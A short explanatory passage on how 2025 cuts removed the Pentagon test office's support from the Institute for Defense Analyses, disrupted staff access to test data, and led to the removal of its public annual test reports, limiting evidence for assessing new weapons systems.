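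Good test records also depend on the organizations that keep them. The 2025 cuts ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. According to the Office of Senator Warren, staff had trouble overseeing programs for about two months because they could not access the data. By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports described how earlier systems performed in realistic tests, which is some of the evidence an assessor would need to justify a prior for a new system.
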